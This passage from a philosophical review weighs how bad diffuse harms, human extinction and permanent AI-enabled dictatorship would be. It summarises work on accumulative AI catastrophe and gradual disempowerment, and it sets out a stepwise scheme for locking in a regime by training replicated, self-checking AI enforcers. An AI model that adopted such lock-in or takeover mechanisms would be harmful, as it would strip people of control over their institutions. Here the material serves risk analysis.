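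One can also reject one of the steps. Dorsey (2009) argues that no number of headaches is as bad as the loss of a good life, which gives such a loss lexical priority over headaches. Other philosophers give lexical priority to extreme suffering. It is hard to say where in the series the break comes. Temkin once suggested that two years of torture might score 7 for badness, while a hangnail could never score more than 1. Norcross replies that if every life in the series is worse than the last, the scores must keep rising from 7. If they ever fall to 1, then at some step, doubling the length of a pain and making it very slightly milder must make the life better.

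The break need not be sharp if some pairs in the middle of the series are on a par, or if it is vague which is worse. Either possibility makes it easier to reject a step, but also leaves part of the ranking incomplete.

Voorhoeve can avoid the conflict because his principle is about what we ought to do. At every step from 100 deaths to scenario D, the losses on the two sides are similar enough to be relevant to each other, so he can recommend preventing the loss that affects more people. If the annual loss in D were slightly smaller, he could also recommend preventing the 100 deaths instead of D. Neither recommendation implies that one outcome is worse than the other. His principle therefore cannot supply the measure of badness that a funder needs to work out the value of an effort. Horton (2021) finds in *Partial aggregation in ethics* that such views also run into difficulties when used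 to rank several options.

Herlitz (2018), in *Committing to Priorities*, argues that spectrum arguments can arise in health care and often leave no best option. He proposes first discarding any option that is worse than some alternative and not better in any relevant dimension. To choose among the rest, a society would cap the values it uses, based on collective commitments. It might decide, for instance, that relieving minor ailments can never count for more than a fixed total. Such a cap would settle the choice, but the society would still have to justify where it set the cap.

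### Adding the same harm to both sides

Joe Horton has also objected that limited aggregation gives strange results when people are added to the groups. Suppose we can save either ten people from losing an arm or a million people from losing a finger. Lost fingers are relevant to lost arms, and a million of them are enough to outweigh ten arms, so we should save the finger group. Now suppose each group gains one person who will otherwise die, and the finger group also gains one who will otherwise lose an arm. More has been added to the finger group, so we should still save it. But lost fingers are irrelevant to a death, and there is now a death at stake on each side. Limited aggregation therefore leaves us to compare a death and ten arms with a death and one arm, which means we should save the arm group.

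Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, calls this one horn of a dilemma. On the other horn, two groups that would each lose separately can win when combined, even though the groups that beat them are combined too. Hart argues that neither result is fatal to limited aggregation. One possible defence is that the force of a claim depends on what else is at stake. Someone who could reasonably ask for help with a finger when others might lose an arm can't reasonably ask for it when others might die. This explains why the verdict changes, but it also means that the seriousness of a diffuse harm depends on the alternatives, so a charity could not assign it a fixed place on a list.

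### When the small harm is a small risk of death

Suppose ten million people have headaches, and a pill would cure each person's headache but carry a one-in-a-million risk of killing them. Most people would take the pill, and few would blame a doctor for offering it. If everyone takes it, about ten people will die.

Norcross (1998) argues in *Great harms from small benefits grow* that most of us already accept trading lives for headaches. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, because about five of them would die. It is also better for five million people to run that risk than for them all to have a headache for a day. Therefore, one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

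The philosopher Tom Dougherty argues that if we may never provide small benefits to many people instead of saving a life, we also may not expose people to negligible risks of death for their own small benefit. That would rule out many ordinary acts, such as driving a friend to the airport. *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks* replies that the argument depends on an ambiguity about what is permissible, since imposing each risk can be permissible on its own even if imposing all of them together is not.

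Repeated choices make the problem harder. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, points out that if we keep accepting small risks of death to prevent headaches, someone is sure to die eventually, yet continuing still seems permissible. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that limited aggregation gives unacceptable verdicts when cases involve both risk and several decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the same difficulty arises without risk. Wu thinks limited aggregation really conflicts with certain principles about how choices over time should fit together, and rejects those principles.

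Curran applies limited aggregation to AI risk. A philanthropist can either pay for treatment that saves ten patients who would otherwise certainly die, or fund research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment, but it lowers each person's risk of death by only 1 in 2 million.

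To decide whether such a small reduction is relevant, Curran describes Harry, who sees a child choking across a dangerous road. Harry would face a very small chance of being killed by a car if he crossed, but most people think he must cross anyway. On Curran's reasoning, a tiny risk of death is therefore not relevant to a child's near-certain death, and Arthur must save the patients.

Arthur could object that deaths matter more than individual risks. If each of the 100 million people faced a separate risk, he could expect the research to save about 50 of them, and could justify his choice to the patients by pointing to the deaths it would prevent. But everyone in the country faces the same catastrophe, which will almost certainly not happen, so the research will almost certainly save nobody. Curran concludes that limited aggregation favours the patients even if we look at who would actually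 die.

This result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to prevent extinction but rejects full aggregation because it lets enough headaches outweigh a death. Suppose a project lowers the probability of extinction by 0.001 percentage points. In expectation it saves 80,000 people alive today, but each person's risk of death falls by only 1 in 100,000. If a gain that small can't count against a certain death, saving ten patients who would otherwise die should come first. A government that followed this rule would neglect preparation for unlikely disasters whenever the same money could save a patient. That seems a good reason to doubt the rule, or at least that Harry's choice is a reliable guide to public policy. Curran acknowledges that people may have different intuitions about more abstract cases.

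On the same measure, diffuse harm can look surprisingly important. Losing 0.4 good life-years for certain is equal to a 1% chance of losing 40. Preventing scenario D for certain would therefore improve each living person's prospects as much as lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point.

### Small harms that lead to a great one

Another reason to worry about AI systems that discriminate, mislead people or take their jobs is that the losses may accumulate *causally*, whether or not they add up morally. They could weaken institutions until society collapses or people lose control of it.

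*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system with an *accumulative* catastrophe, in which smaller disruptions gradually make society less resilient until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Similarly, each emission of greenhouse gas makes very little difference, but together they can change the climate permanently.

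Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has damaged trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments can't coordinate a response because people no longer know what to believe, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

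One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or permanently losing its potential. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread and economic effects of COVID-19 showed. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why humanity would never recover. Another objection is that so many interacting causes cannot be tracked. She proposes regulators for different sectors who would share data and watch for warning signs, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. She does not estimate how much disruption society can withstand, so her scenario shows how a collapse might happen but not how likely it is.

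Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a different process that needs no triggering event. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they depend on human work. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI replaces human work, this dependence on people ends:

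- Companies that keep humans in charge of decisions lose business to faster competitors.
- People stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which makes AI still more necessary.
- Governments that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to represent citizens.
- Companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture in favour of further automation.

The result could be what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative* disempowerment, in which people remain rich but have less and less influence over the economy. It could also be *absolute*, with people unable to afford food, land or energy because AI systems can use them more profitably. Absolute disempowerment could end in extinction. Relative disempowerment might not reduce the number of good life-years, but Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss of human potential.

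The obvious objection is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts for including feedback that makes the problem worse while leaving out feedback that would slow it down. In the past, people have organised against new technologies and changed how societies used them. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but argue that the same changes would make it harder, because workers whom nobody needs can't strike effectively and AI may give governments more influence over public opinion. This is plausible once people have lost most of their economic power, but less convincing for the early stages, when workers and voters still have theirs. Jedlička does not think resistance would necessarily make the transition safe, since it could lead to serious social conflict.

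These disputes are about how societies work. They don't depend on whether a billion small losses are worse than one death, because the eventual harm to each victim is great. Even someone who rejects all aggregation can worry about misinformation if it might lead to a war that kills people. Curran's problem about small risks still applies to the causal argument, however, since any one reform would probably reduce the chance of collapse only slightly.

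A funder can estimate scenario D's direct harm and its effect on extinction risk separately. The direct loss is 3.2 billion good life-years, which is 1% of what people alive today would lose in scenario E. If the same confusion and loss of skill also raised the probability of extinction by more than one percentage point, the expected loss from that extra risk would exceed the direct loss. If future generations count as well, an increase of 1 in 2.5 million would be enough. A funder who thinks small harms never add up would put the direct loss at zero but would still have to estimate the added extinction risk.

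The two arguments can also favour different policies. If small losses simply add up, it makes sense to reduce whichever are largest in total. If the danger is collapse or disempowerment, it is more important to reduce those that weaken people's ability to respond. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread use of AI to lost jobs and then to people who cannot afford to live. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's basic needs are met.

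## How bad human extinction would be

How much a small increase in extinction risk matters depends on how bad extinction would be. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree widely about how bad it would be, because they count different losses.

### Three losses in one event

Extinction would kill everyone alive, prevent the birth of everyone who would have lived later, and end human culture along with every project that people hoped others would continue. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) separates the deaths from the other losses by imagining that people discover how to live for a thousand years, but only in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. Anyone who finds this terrible must care about something other than early deaths.

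In scenario E, the deaths alone remove 320 billion good life-years. On the *total view*, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who would ever have lived, the loss is 8,000 trillion good life-years, or 25,000 times as much. This ratio is a million years divided by 40 years, so it depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. If that were only a thousand years, the ratio would be 25.

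Neither figure includes the end of culture. Several philosophers think humanity's survival has value beyond the welfare of future people. Johann Frick compares humanity to a great work of art, which is valuable for its own sake. Samuel Scheffler thinks the value of humanity itself gives us a reason to continue the chain of generations. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that extinction would wrong those in the past who made sacrifices for their descendants.

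In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues against giving humanity's survival any value beyond the welfare of the people who live. The argument starts with a future in which every life is barely not worth living. The lives are then improved one at a time until all are barely worth living. Just before the halfway point, total welfare is very slightly negative. If survival has any value of its own, that value will outweigh the negative welfare there, so we should prefer a future of mostly bad lives to extinction. Restricting survival's value to futures with positive total welfare would avoid this conclusion, but Fanciullo considers such restrictions arbitrary.

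The first result may be tolerable. People sometimes put up with a few slightly miserable years to finish a book, and this isn't obviously a mistake. But they choose this for themselves, and nobody can ask future people whether they would accept slightly bad lives for the sake of art and science.

### Peace, near-extinction and extinction

The best-known argument about how much extinction would matter is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asks whether the gap is greater between peace and the first war or between the two wars. He thought the second gap was "very much greater", though he expected most people to choose the first. His reason was that the Earth will remain habitable for at least a billion years, while civilisation is only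 a few thousand years old.

The figures from scenario E show how each answer could be right. Suppose the population recovers within a thousand years of the smaller war.

| Whose lives count | Gap between peace and 99% dead | Gap between 99% and 100% dead |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 316.8 billion good life-years | 3.2 billion |
| Everyone | At most 8 trillion | At least 7,992 trillion |

If only people alive now count, the first gap is 99 times the second, but on the total view the second is at least 999 times the first. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, makes the same comparison, assuming a future of a billion years, and finds that the second gap is more than a million times the first.

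He also shows how this affects the choice of where to donate. In his example, a sum spent on mosquito nets saves an expected 630 years of life. The same sum could instead lower the probability of extinction by one in a million billion, which saves an expected 9,000 years or so. If only people alive now count, that reduction is worth less than three hours of one person's life.

Parfit thought his answer also applied to people who don't judge outcomes by adding up happiness. Those who care most about science, art and progress towards a just world should also find the second gap much greater, since the highest achievements would probably come in the centuries that extinction removes. Both groups have to assume that the survivors of the smaller war would rebuild. If civilisation never recovered, the first gap would include most of the losses that otherwise make the second so large.

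### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, extends the argument beyond the Earth. It has four main premises:

1. **Room for people.** An advanced civilisation could settle other stars. There are about ten trillion in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If ten billion people could live around each one, 10²³ people could be alive at once. If computers could run human minds, the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ lives a century.
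2. **Lives worth living.** Bostrom thinks this a weak assumption, because people commonly regard even present lives as worth living, and a civilisation able to settle the stars could probably provide at least tolerable conditions.
3. **Equal weight.** A happy life doesn't count for less because it comes later or because many other people are happy. The argument still works if this premise is somewhat relaxed.
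4. **Plenty of time.** Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything we do now could delay the settlement of space by only years or decades.

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should try above all to minimise existential risk. The first three premises alone seem to favour haste, since each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives, even without counting minds on computers. The fourth reverses this, and Bostrom calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

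There is a further assumption, that if humanity survives the present dangers it will probably last for a very long time. Suppose instead that the probability of extinction is r in every century, for ever, and that each century humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then

V = v × (1 − r) / r

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only as much as four centuries. In scenario E, a century is worth 800 billion good life-years, so extinction would destroy 3.2 trillion instead of 8,000 trillion. Eliminating this century's risk would add only one century's worth of value, because every later century would be just as dangerous. Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds only if the risk falls a long way and stays low. Settling many stars might achieve that, since few disasters could reach them all, but a hostile AI system might be able to follow people wherever they went.

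### Counting only people who exist

On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. On this view, Bostrom says, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a disaster in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important, but it would not come before everything else. *The Person-affecting Value of Existential Risk Reduction* similarly argues that billions of premature deaths are reason enough to pay for even fairly small reductions in the risk.

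Bostrom argues that if some people alive today have even a 1% chance of living long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, perhaps for billions of years, they too could lose an astronomical amount through extinction. They would then have a reason to want advanced technology soon, before they die of old age, even if developing it faster is somewhat less safe.

The main difficulty for person-affecting views is the *non-identity problem*, which arises when a choice changes who is born, as with the advice to delay pregnancy during the Zika epidemic. In Parfit's example, Clare can conceive a child now who would have a good life but die at 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child who would live to 80. Most people think she should wait, but on a strict person-affecting view having the first child isn't worse, because it isn't worse for anyone.

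The strict view also implies that a cheap energy policy can cause deadly floods and heat waves centuries later without making anything worse, since the victims would never have been born under a cleaner policy.

Scenario O raises the problem too. After a few generations, no one living under the dictatorship would have existed without it, so only people alive at the start would be worse off. They would lose 96 billion good life-years in total. The same people would lose 320 billion in an extinction, which makes extinction three and a third times as bad. The total view gives the same ratio. The dictatorship is thousands of times worse than extinction only if we count the losses of everyone who is born but ignore people who are never born.

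Someone who accepts the strict view must therefore disregard nearly a million years of oppression. The philosopher David Boonin avoids part of this problem. He accepts that choices like Clare's can make things go much worse, but denies that they are wrong if they are worse for no one. This may help someone judging Clare, but a funder comparing catastrophes needs to know only which outcomes are worse. Parfit hoped that a wider person-affecting principle would solve the problem, but the draft he submitted the day before he died was unfinished.

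### Happy lives and miserable lives

Many people who reject the strict view still doubt that it is good to create happy people. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* gives John Broome's example of a couple who decide against having a child because they expect to be happier without one. Few people think that the happiness the child would have had was even a slight reason to have the child. But most would see a strong reason not to have a child who would suffer terribly. This is the *asymmetry*, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not good.

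The asymmetry can make extinction seem desirable, because future happy lives would count for nothing in favor of survival while every miserable one would count against it. In scenario E, if one future life-year in 25,000 had a value of −1, the misery would add up to 320 billion, as much as everyone alive today would lose by dying. Any more misery would make extinction the better outcome, even if all other lives were wonderful.

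It is also hard to say what "not good" means. If it means that adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before, then having either of Clare's two possible children would be exactly as good as having no child. The two outcomes would therefore be equally good, and she would have no reason to wait. A defender of neutrality can reply that having either child is incommensurable with having none. But then a future full of happy people is also incommensurable with an empty one, and the deaths of everyone alive today may be too small a difference to make the empty future worse, so we might be unable to say that extinction is bad at all.

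### Limits on the value of numbers

The total view avoids these problems but implies what Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population would be better even if its members' lives were barely worth living. If a year of a good life has a value of 1 and a year of a life barely worth living can have a value of 0.01, a future with slightly more than 800 billion people alive at a time, all with lives barely worth living, is better than one with eight billion people living good lives.

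One response is to cap the value of numbers, so that beyond some point more happy people add no value in any one period. Parfit shows why it is much harder to cap the badness of suffering. He imagines one hell in which ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years, and another in which ten million people suffer it for fifty years minus a day. The second is surely worse, and it is very implausible that beyond some number further victims don't matter.

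But if happiness has a cap and suffering does not, a large enough population will be bad overall. Parfit imagines an enormous civilisation in which almost everyone has a far better life than ours, but one person in every ten billion has an illness that makes life not worth living. As the population grows, the suffering increases without limit, but once the cap is reached, extra happiness adds nothing. Eventually it would be better if nobody existed. If the same people lived in different centuries, each century would be good, because the cap applies separately to each period. Parfit could not believe that timing alone could matter so much.

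A cap on the value of each period hardly changes the result in scenario E, because the population is never larger than it is today and the value of each century still adds to the total. But it greatly reduces the value of the 10²³ people in Bostrom's argument. A cap on the value of all of history would limit the loss in scenario E, but it would also make the value of the next generation depend on how many people lived in ancient times.

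### Whether the future would be good

All these calculations assume that a typical future life would be worth living. If future lives were bad on balance, extinction would be a gain on the total view.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the fullest case for optimism in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They argue mainly that our descendants will probably care about the welfare of other beings, at least after reflection, and will have the technology to act on their values. They also point out that if humans died out, another civilisation might settle space and treat others worse, and that our descendants might be able to relieve suffering that already exists. Work to prevent extinction also tends to make other disasters less likely.

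The argument relies on people acting on their better values. Industrial farming grew greatly during a century when moral concern widened in many other ways, so people can cause more suffering even while their principles improve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect factory farming to end or become more humane. That would reduce the suffering of farmed animals but wouldn't guarantee that people treated digital minds any better.

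Pilz, Bergman and colleagues wrote a reply for a contest that invited criticism, and chose their side before doing most of the research. They stress that the value of preventing extinction depends on what would remain afterwards:

- **Animals.** An engineered disease might kill every human but leave most animals alive. If the lives of wild animals are bad on average, which researchers dispute, humans might one day have helped them. Humans might also have spread them to other planets.
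- **Successor species.** Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere, and it is unclear whether its civilisation would be better or worse than ours.
- **AI descendants.** A system that wiped out humanity might be conscious itself or create other conscious minds. If it were not conscious and left nothing alive, there would be no welfare at all.

AI descendants could completely change the result for scenario E. A trillion digital minds living good lives for 8,000 years would have as much welfare as humanity loses. If they instead suffered as in scenario S, the loss would double. Anyone who values human culture for its own sake would still regret our disappearance, even if our successors were very happy.

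The co-author who discusses these cases in the reply still thinks that preventing extinction is probably good. They argue that the most is at stake in futures where powerful AI pursues a single goal, and that people are more likely to give such a system a good goal than a bad one. This is plausible for deliberate aims, but less so for suffering that arises as a side effect.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give little weight to the argument that it is safer for humanity to survive now and decide later whether its future is worth having. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* explains that wise and kind descendants would probably make the future good anyway, so the option to end it matters mainly if our descendants are cruel or powerless. In that case, they won't end a bad future just because it would be right to do so.

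A future that is good on average may still not be worth the risk. Suppose survival has a 60% chance of leading to a wonderful future worth +1 and a 40% chance of leading to a miserable one worth −1. The average is +0.2, which is better than extinction at 0. A risk-averse person gives the bad result more weight. Under one common rule, that person starts from the worst result and adds the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability:

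−1 + 0.6² × 2 = −0.28

With this risk aversion, extinction seems better than survival. Pettigrew argues that morality requires risk aversion of this general kind, so the case for preventing extinction could become a case for hastening it. He presents this result as troubling and looks for ways to resist it. In the example, the result depends on a high probability of misery. If that probability is below about 29%, survival is still better under the same rule. Lara Buchak, whose theory Pettigrew uses, considers a related choice, however, and concludes that preventing extinction should come before improving the health of people alive today.

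None of these doubts gives much reason to ignore extinction in practice, but they strengthen the case for also spending money on making the future better if humanity survives.

### What the public thinks

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They chose 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second or between the second and third.

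The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the question. One replaced humans with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility. A third reminded participants that humanity could have a long future unless everyone died. The last described a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table shows how many thought the second gap was greater, which would make extinction uniquely bad.

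| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about the plain version. Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The results from the zebra version support the claim about victims, and the results from the version with the reminder support the claim about the long term. The evidence from the sterility version is weaker, because its difference from the plain version was not statistically significant in the US sample.

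Participants who read the plain version also weren't told whether the survivors would recover or how good their future would be. In a separate US sample, people on average expected the future to be about as good as the present and were nearly neutral on whether an extra happy person makes the world better. Someone with those beliefs could think carefully about the long term and still find the first gap greater. In the version with the wonderful future, participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so we can't tell how many were thinking of that loss and how many were thinking of the happy lives.

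The US and Oxford surveys were repeats by the same researchers. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that between 66% and 70% of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction would be bad, and fewer than 10% thought it would be good, though the study did not use the three outcomes again. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die.

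People's priorities about extinction seem inconsistent. In one study, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority. In another, where participants ranked this goal against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, but thought the chance would have to be 30% to deserve the highest priority.

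Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these judgements. Some participants first considered a risk to a city of a million people, which lowered the median chance they required from 20% to 9.5%. Others spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by consequences. Neither exercise changed how participants ranked extinction against other issues. A low priority ranking is therefore poor evidence of how bad people think extinction would be.

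### What these intuitions can support

Survey results can't settle how bad extinction is, since most people could be mistaken. They can still contribute to what the philosopher John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*, in which we adjust principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. *Zika, contraception and the non-identity problem*, which reports a public survey on the choices Parfit describes, suggests that philosophers should re-examine an argument if its conclusion differs greatly from what most people think.

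*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) found that participants considered it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, which counts somewhat against the view that creating happy people is neutral. But participants also preferred to add suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised average welfare, and their preference for better total welfare became stronger when they were asked to reflect. One commenter on *The psychology of population ethics* objects that people find it very hard to consider only the new person, and may call a happy life good because they are thinking of the parents.

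Judgements deserve more trust when they survive changes in wording. In nearly every group and version of the survey, more than three quarters of participants ranked "no catastrophe" as the best outcome and extinction as the worst, although only 66% of the Oxford students did so in the plain version. Participants' views on the size of the gaps between outcomes changed greatly when the survey included a few extra sentences. The surveys therefore support ranking extinction as worse than near-extinction, but they provide little basis for saying how much worse.

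## How bad permanent oppression would be

Extinction ends all future human life. Under a permanent dictatorship, people go on living but their lives are worse, so how bad it is depends on how long the regime lasts and what life under it is like.

### What could make a dictatorship permanent

No dictatorship has lasted more than a tiny fraction of the million years in scenario O. Rulers die, subjects rebel, other countries invade, and new inventions upset the balance of power. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove all these causes of change.

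A ruler's death matters less if the ruler's values survive it. Forethought imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer, or trained an AI system to imitate him closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. A ruler could also use AI to enforce a fixed constitution:

1. The ruler trains an AI system to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
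2. The system takes charge of the police and the army, whose robots also obey the constitution.
3. The ruler stores copies of the system in several places, so that nobody can easily destroy it.
4. As the working copies learn and change, the original version regularly checks that they still have the same goal.

Forethought compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

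A regime that controls the whole world is no longer in danger of invasion. Several rival regimes could also become permanent if humanity settles space and star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. Inventions would become rarer as people ran out of things to discover.

A ruler wouldn't need all these advantages at the start. Someone who could hold power for ten years might use the time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the chance of losing power is 20% in the first period, 10% in the second, and keeps halving, the regime has about a 65% chance of never falling.

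If the chance of collapse stops shrinking, the regime will eventually fall. With a 1% chance of collapse in every century, it lasts about 10,000 years on average, a hundredth as long as in scenario O. To have an even chance of surviving for a million years, it would have to keep that chance to about 1 in 14,000 per century.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that concentrated power is not inherently permanent, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the means of correcting it would fail. An AI system that enforces a constitution would be one explanation. But engineers would have to give the system a goal that it would keep and interpret correctly for a million years, and nobody can reliably do that today. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that any regime could last for ever, because even one that dominated Earth would face competition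 from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, though that is still a thousand times as long as scenario O.

AI can also strengthen oppression without any of these future technologies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different political regimes and finds that the features that help authoritarian control don't depend much on the type of regime. They include centralised databases, gaps in oversight and too much reliance on automated decisions. The systems don't need to be advanced or even very accurate. This helps explain how an oppressive regime could survive its first ten years, but it is not evidence that one could last a million years.

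### When oppression is worse than extinction

Scenario O's loss of 2,400 trillion good life-years comes from eight billion people each losing 0.3 a year for a million years. To compare other dictatorships with extinction, let N be the number of people alive at a time, T the number of years, and w the average value of a year under the regime. On the total view,

loss from oppression = N × T × (1 − w)

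loss from extinction = N × T

With equal population and duration, permanent oppression is worse than extinction only if the average life under it is worse than nothing (w < 0).

| Average value of a year under the regime | Loss over a million years, in good life-years | Compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (scenario O) | 2,400 trillion | 30% as bad |
| 0.3 | 5,600 trillion | 70% as bad |
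| 0 | 8,000 trillion | Equally bad |
| −0.2 | 9,600 trillion | 20% worse |

The average can stay above 0 even if many people are miserable. If some people's years are worth −1 and everyone else's are worth 0.7, the regime is worse than extinction only if more than 41% of people are miserable.

The total view also has the odd implication that a dictatorship could rank above a free world if it increased the population. A dictatorship with 12 billion subjects at 0.7 each would produce 8.4 billion good life-years every year, compared with 8 billion in the free world. This resembles the Repugnant Conclusion, but is milder.

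Extinction might also leave room for another civilisation to replace ours. Forethought's essay guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would have a better than even chance of eventually building a civilisation. If none did, there would be a roughly even chance of aliens settling our part of space. Together these guesses give about a 75% chance that someone would replace us. If the replacements were as good as a free humanity on average, extinction would lose only 25% of the future's value. Even a dictatorship as mild as scenario O would lose 30% if it kept everyone else out, which would make it worse than extinction.

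This result depends on guesses that nobody can check. It also requires humanity to occupy its part of space for as long as anyone else could have used it. In scenario O, humanity disappears after a million years, so another species could evolve afterwards whether or not there had been a dictatorship.

### Power without mistreatment

A slave with a kind master may be healthy, well fed and cheerful, but the master could stop being kind tomorrow without asking anyone's permission. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, call this *domination*, which means being subject to someone's unchecked will, however well they treat you.

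In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours considers why a dictator with advanced AI might treat people better than past dictators did. AI could produce enough wealth for everyone to live in luxury, and a ruler who could not lose power would have no practical reason to censor or torture opponents. Even so, almost nobody else would have a say in decisions about their own lives, and on some philosophical views justice and political power are valuable in themselves. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes the extreme risk as "enduring and severe global disempowerment" of most people, which could happen without any cruelty.

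One way to count domination is to subtract an amount d from the value of each year. This makes sense only if w leaves domination out, for instance by measuring only health, comfort and happiness. A year in scenario O is then worth 0.7 − d. If d is greater than 0.2, the dictatorship destroys more than half the future's value and passes the lower of the two thresholds that Greaves suggests for an existential catastrophe. The dictatorship is worse than extinction only if d is greater than 0.7, which would mean that domination outweighs everything good in people's lives. Some people would rather die than live as subjects, but that is a choice about their own lives, and extinction would impose it on everyone.

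Counting violations of rights gives a different answer. If people live for 80 years, about 100 trillion would spend their lives under the dictatorship, 12,500 times as many as an extinction would kill. People who are never born have no rights for extinction to violate. But killing someone is a much more serious violation than denying them a vote, so we again have to decide whether many smaller wrongs can outweigh fewer great ones. Many people who believe in rights also think of them as limits on what anyone may do, and do not try to minimise the total number of violations. On their view, seizing power is wrong, but we can't infer from that how bad the resulting world would be.

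### Contented subjects

Forethought expects that once AI is advanced enough, a dictatorship's subjects would sincerely support it, whereas in most fiction they secretly hate it. Most of the population would probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody had chosen, and a regime might be able to choose the preferences of human children as well. Because its subjects would have been designed to support it, the regime wouldn't need to watch them.

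If how good a life is depends only on how it feels, or only on whether the person gets what they want, these subjects' years could be worth 1, and there would be no loss on the total view. Their lives are worse than free ones only if things like freedom and knowledge make a life better whether or not the person cares about them.

It matters how the subjects came to be content. Some might have been free once and learned to want less, as people sometimes do when they adapt to a disability. The philosopher Jon Elster called such wishes *adaptive preferences* and compared them to the fable of the fox who decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. In these cases we can look at what people wanted before, and ask whether they would still approve of the change if they understood what had caused it. That test doesn't work for subjects designed to be content from the start, because they have no earlier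 wishes and would never have existed without the regime.

Parents and schools also shape what children want, and we don't dismiss adults' happiness just because of their upbringing. But most children can grow up to reject what their parents taught them. Subjects who can't object would have approved of almost any regime, so their approval is very weak evidence that their regime is good. For the same reason, surveying them would not give a trustworthy value for w.

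None of this proves that their lives are bad. Someone might look closely at such a society and conclude that w is close to 1. They could still worry that nobody in it would notice if the regime were doing something terrible, such as making digital minds suffer.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Later generations could correct some of those mistakes because they were free to disagree. A dictator is less likely to hear disagreement. *The value of moral diversity* suggests that someone who takes power alone could end up surrounded by people who depend on them completely and don't dare to argue for different values.

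Ordinary democracies could lose this ability too. Forethought cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a society whose members live forever, or design their children to share their values, could stop improving even without a dictator.

80,000 Hours accepts that a ruler who wanted to find out what was right might do more moral thinking than a free society would, although that thinking would draw on a narrower range of experience. A dictator could also give up power later.

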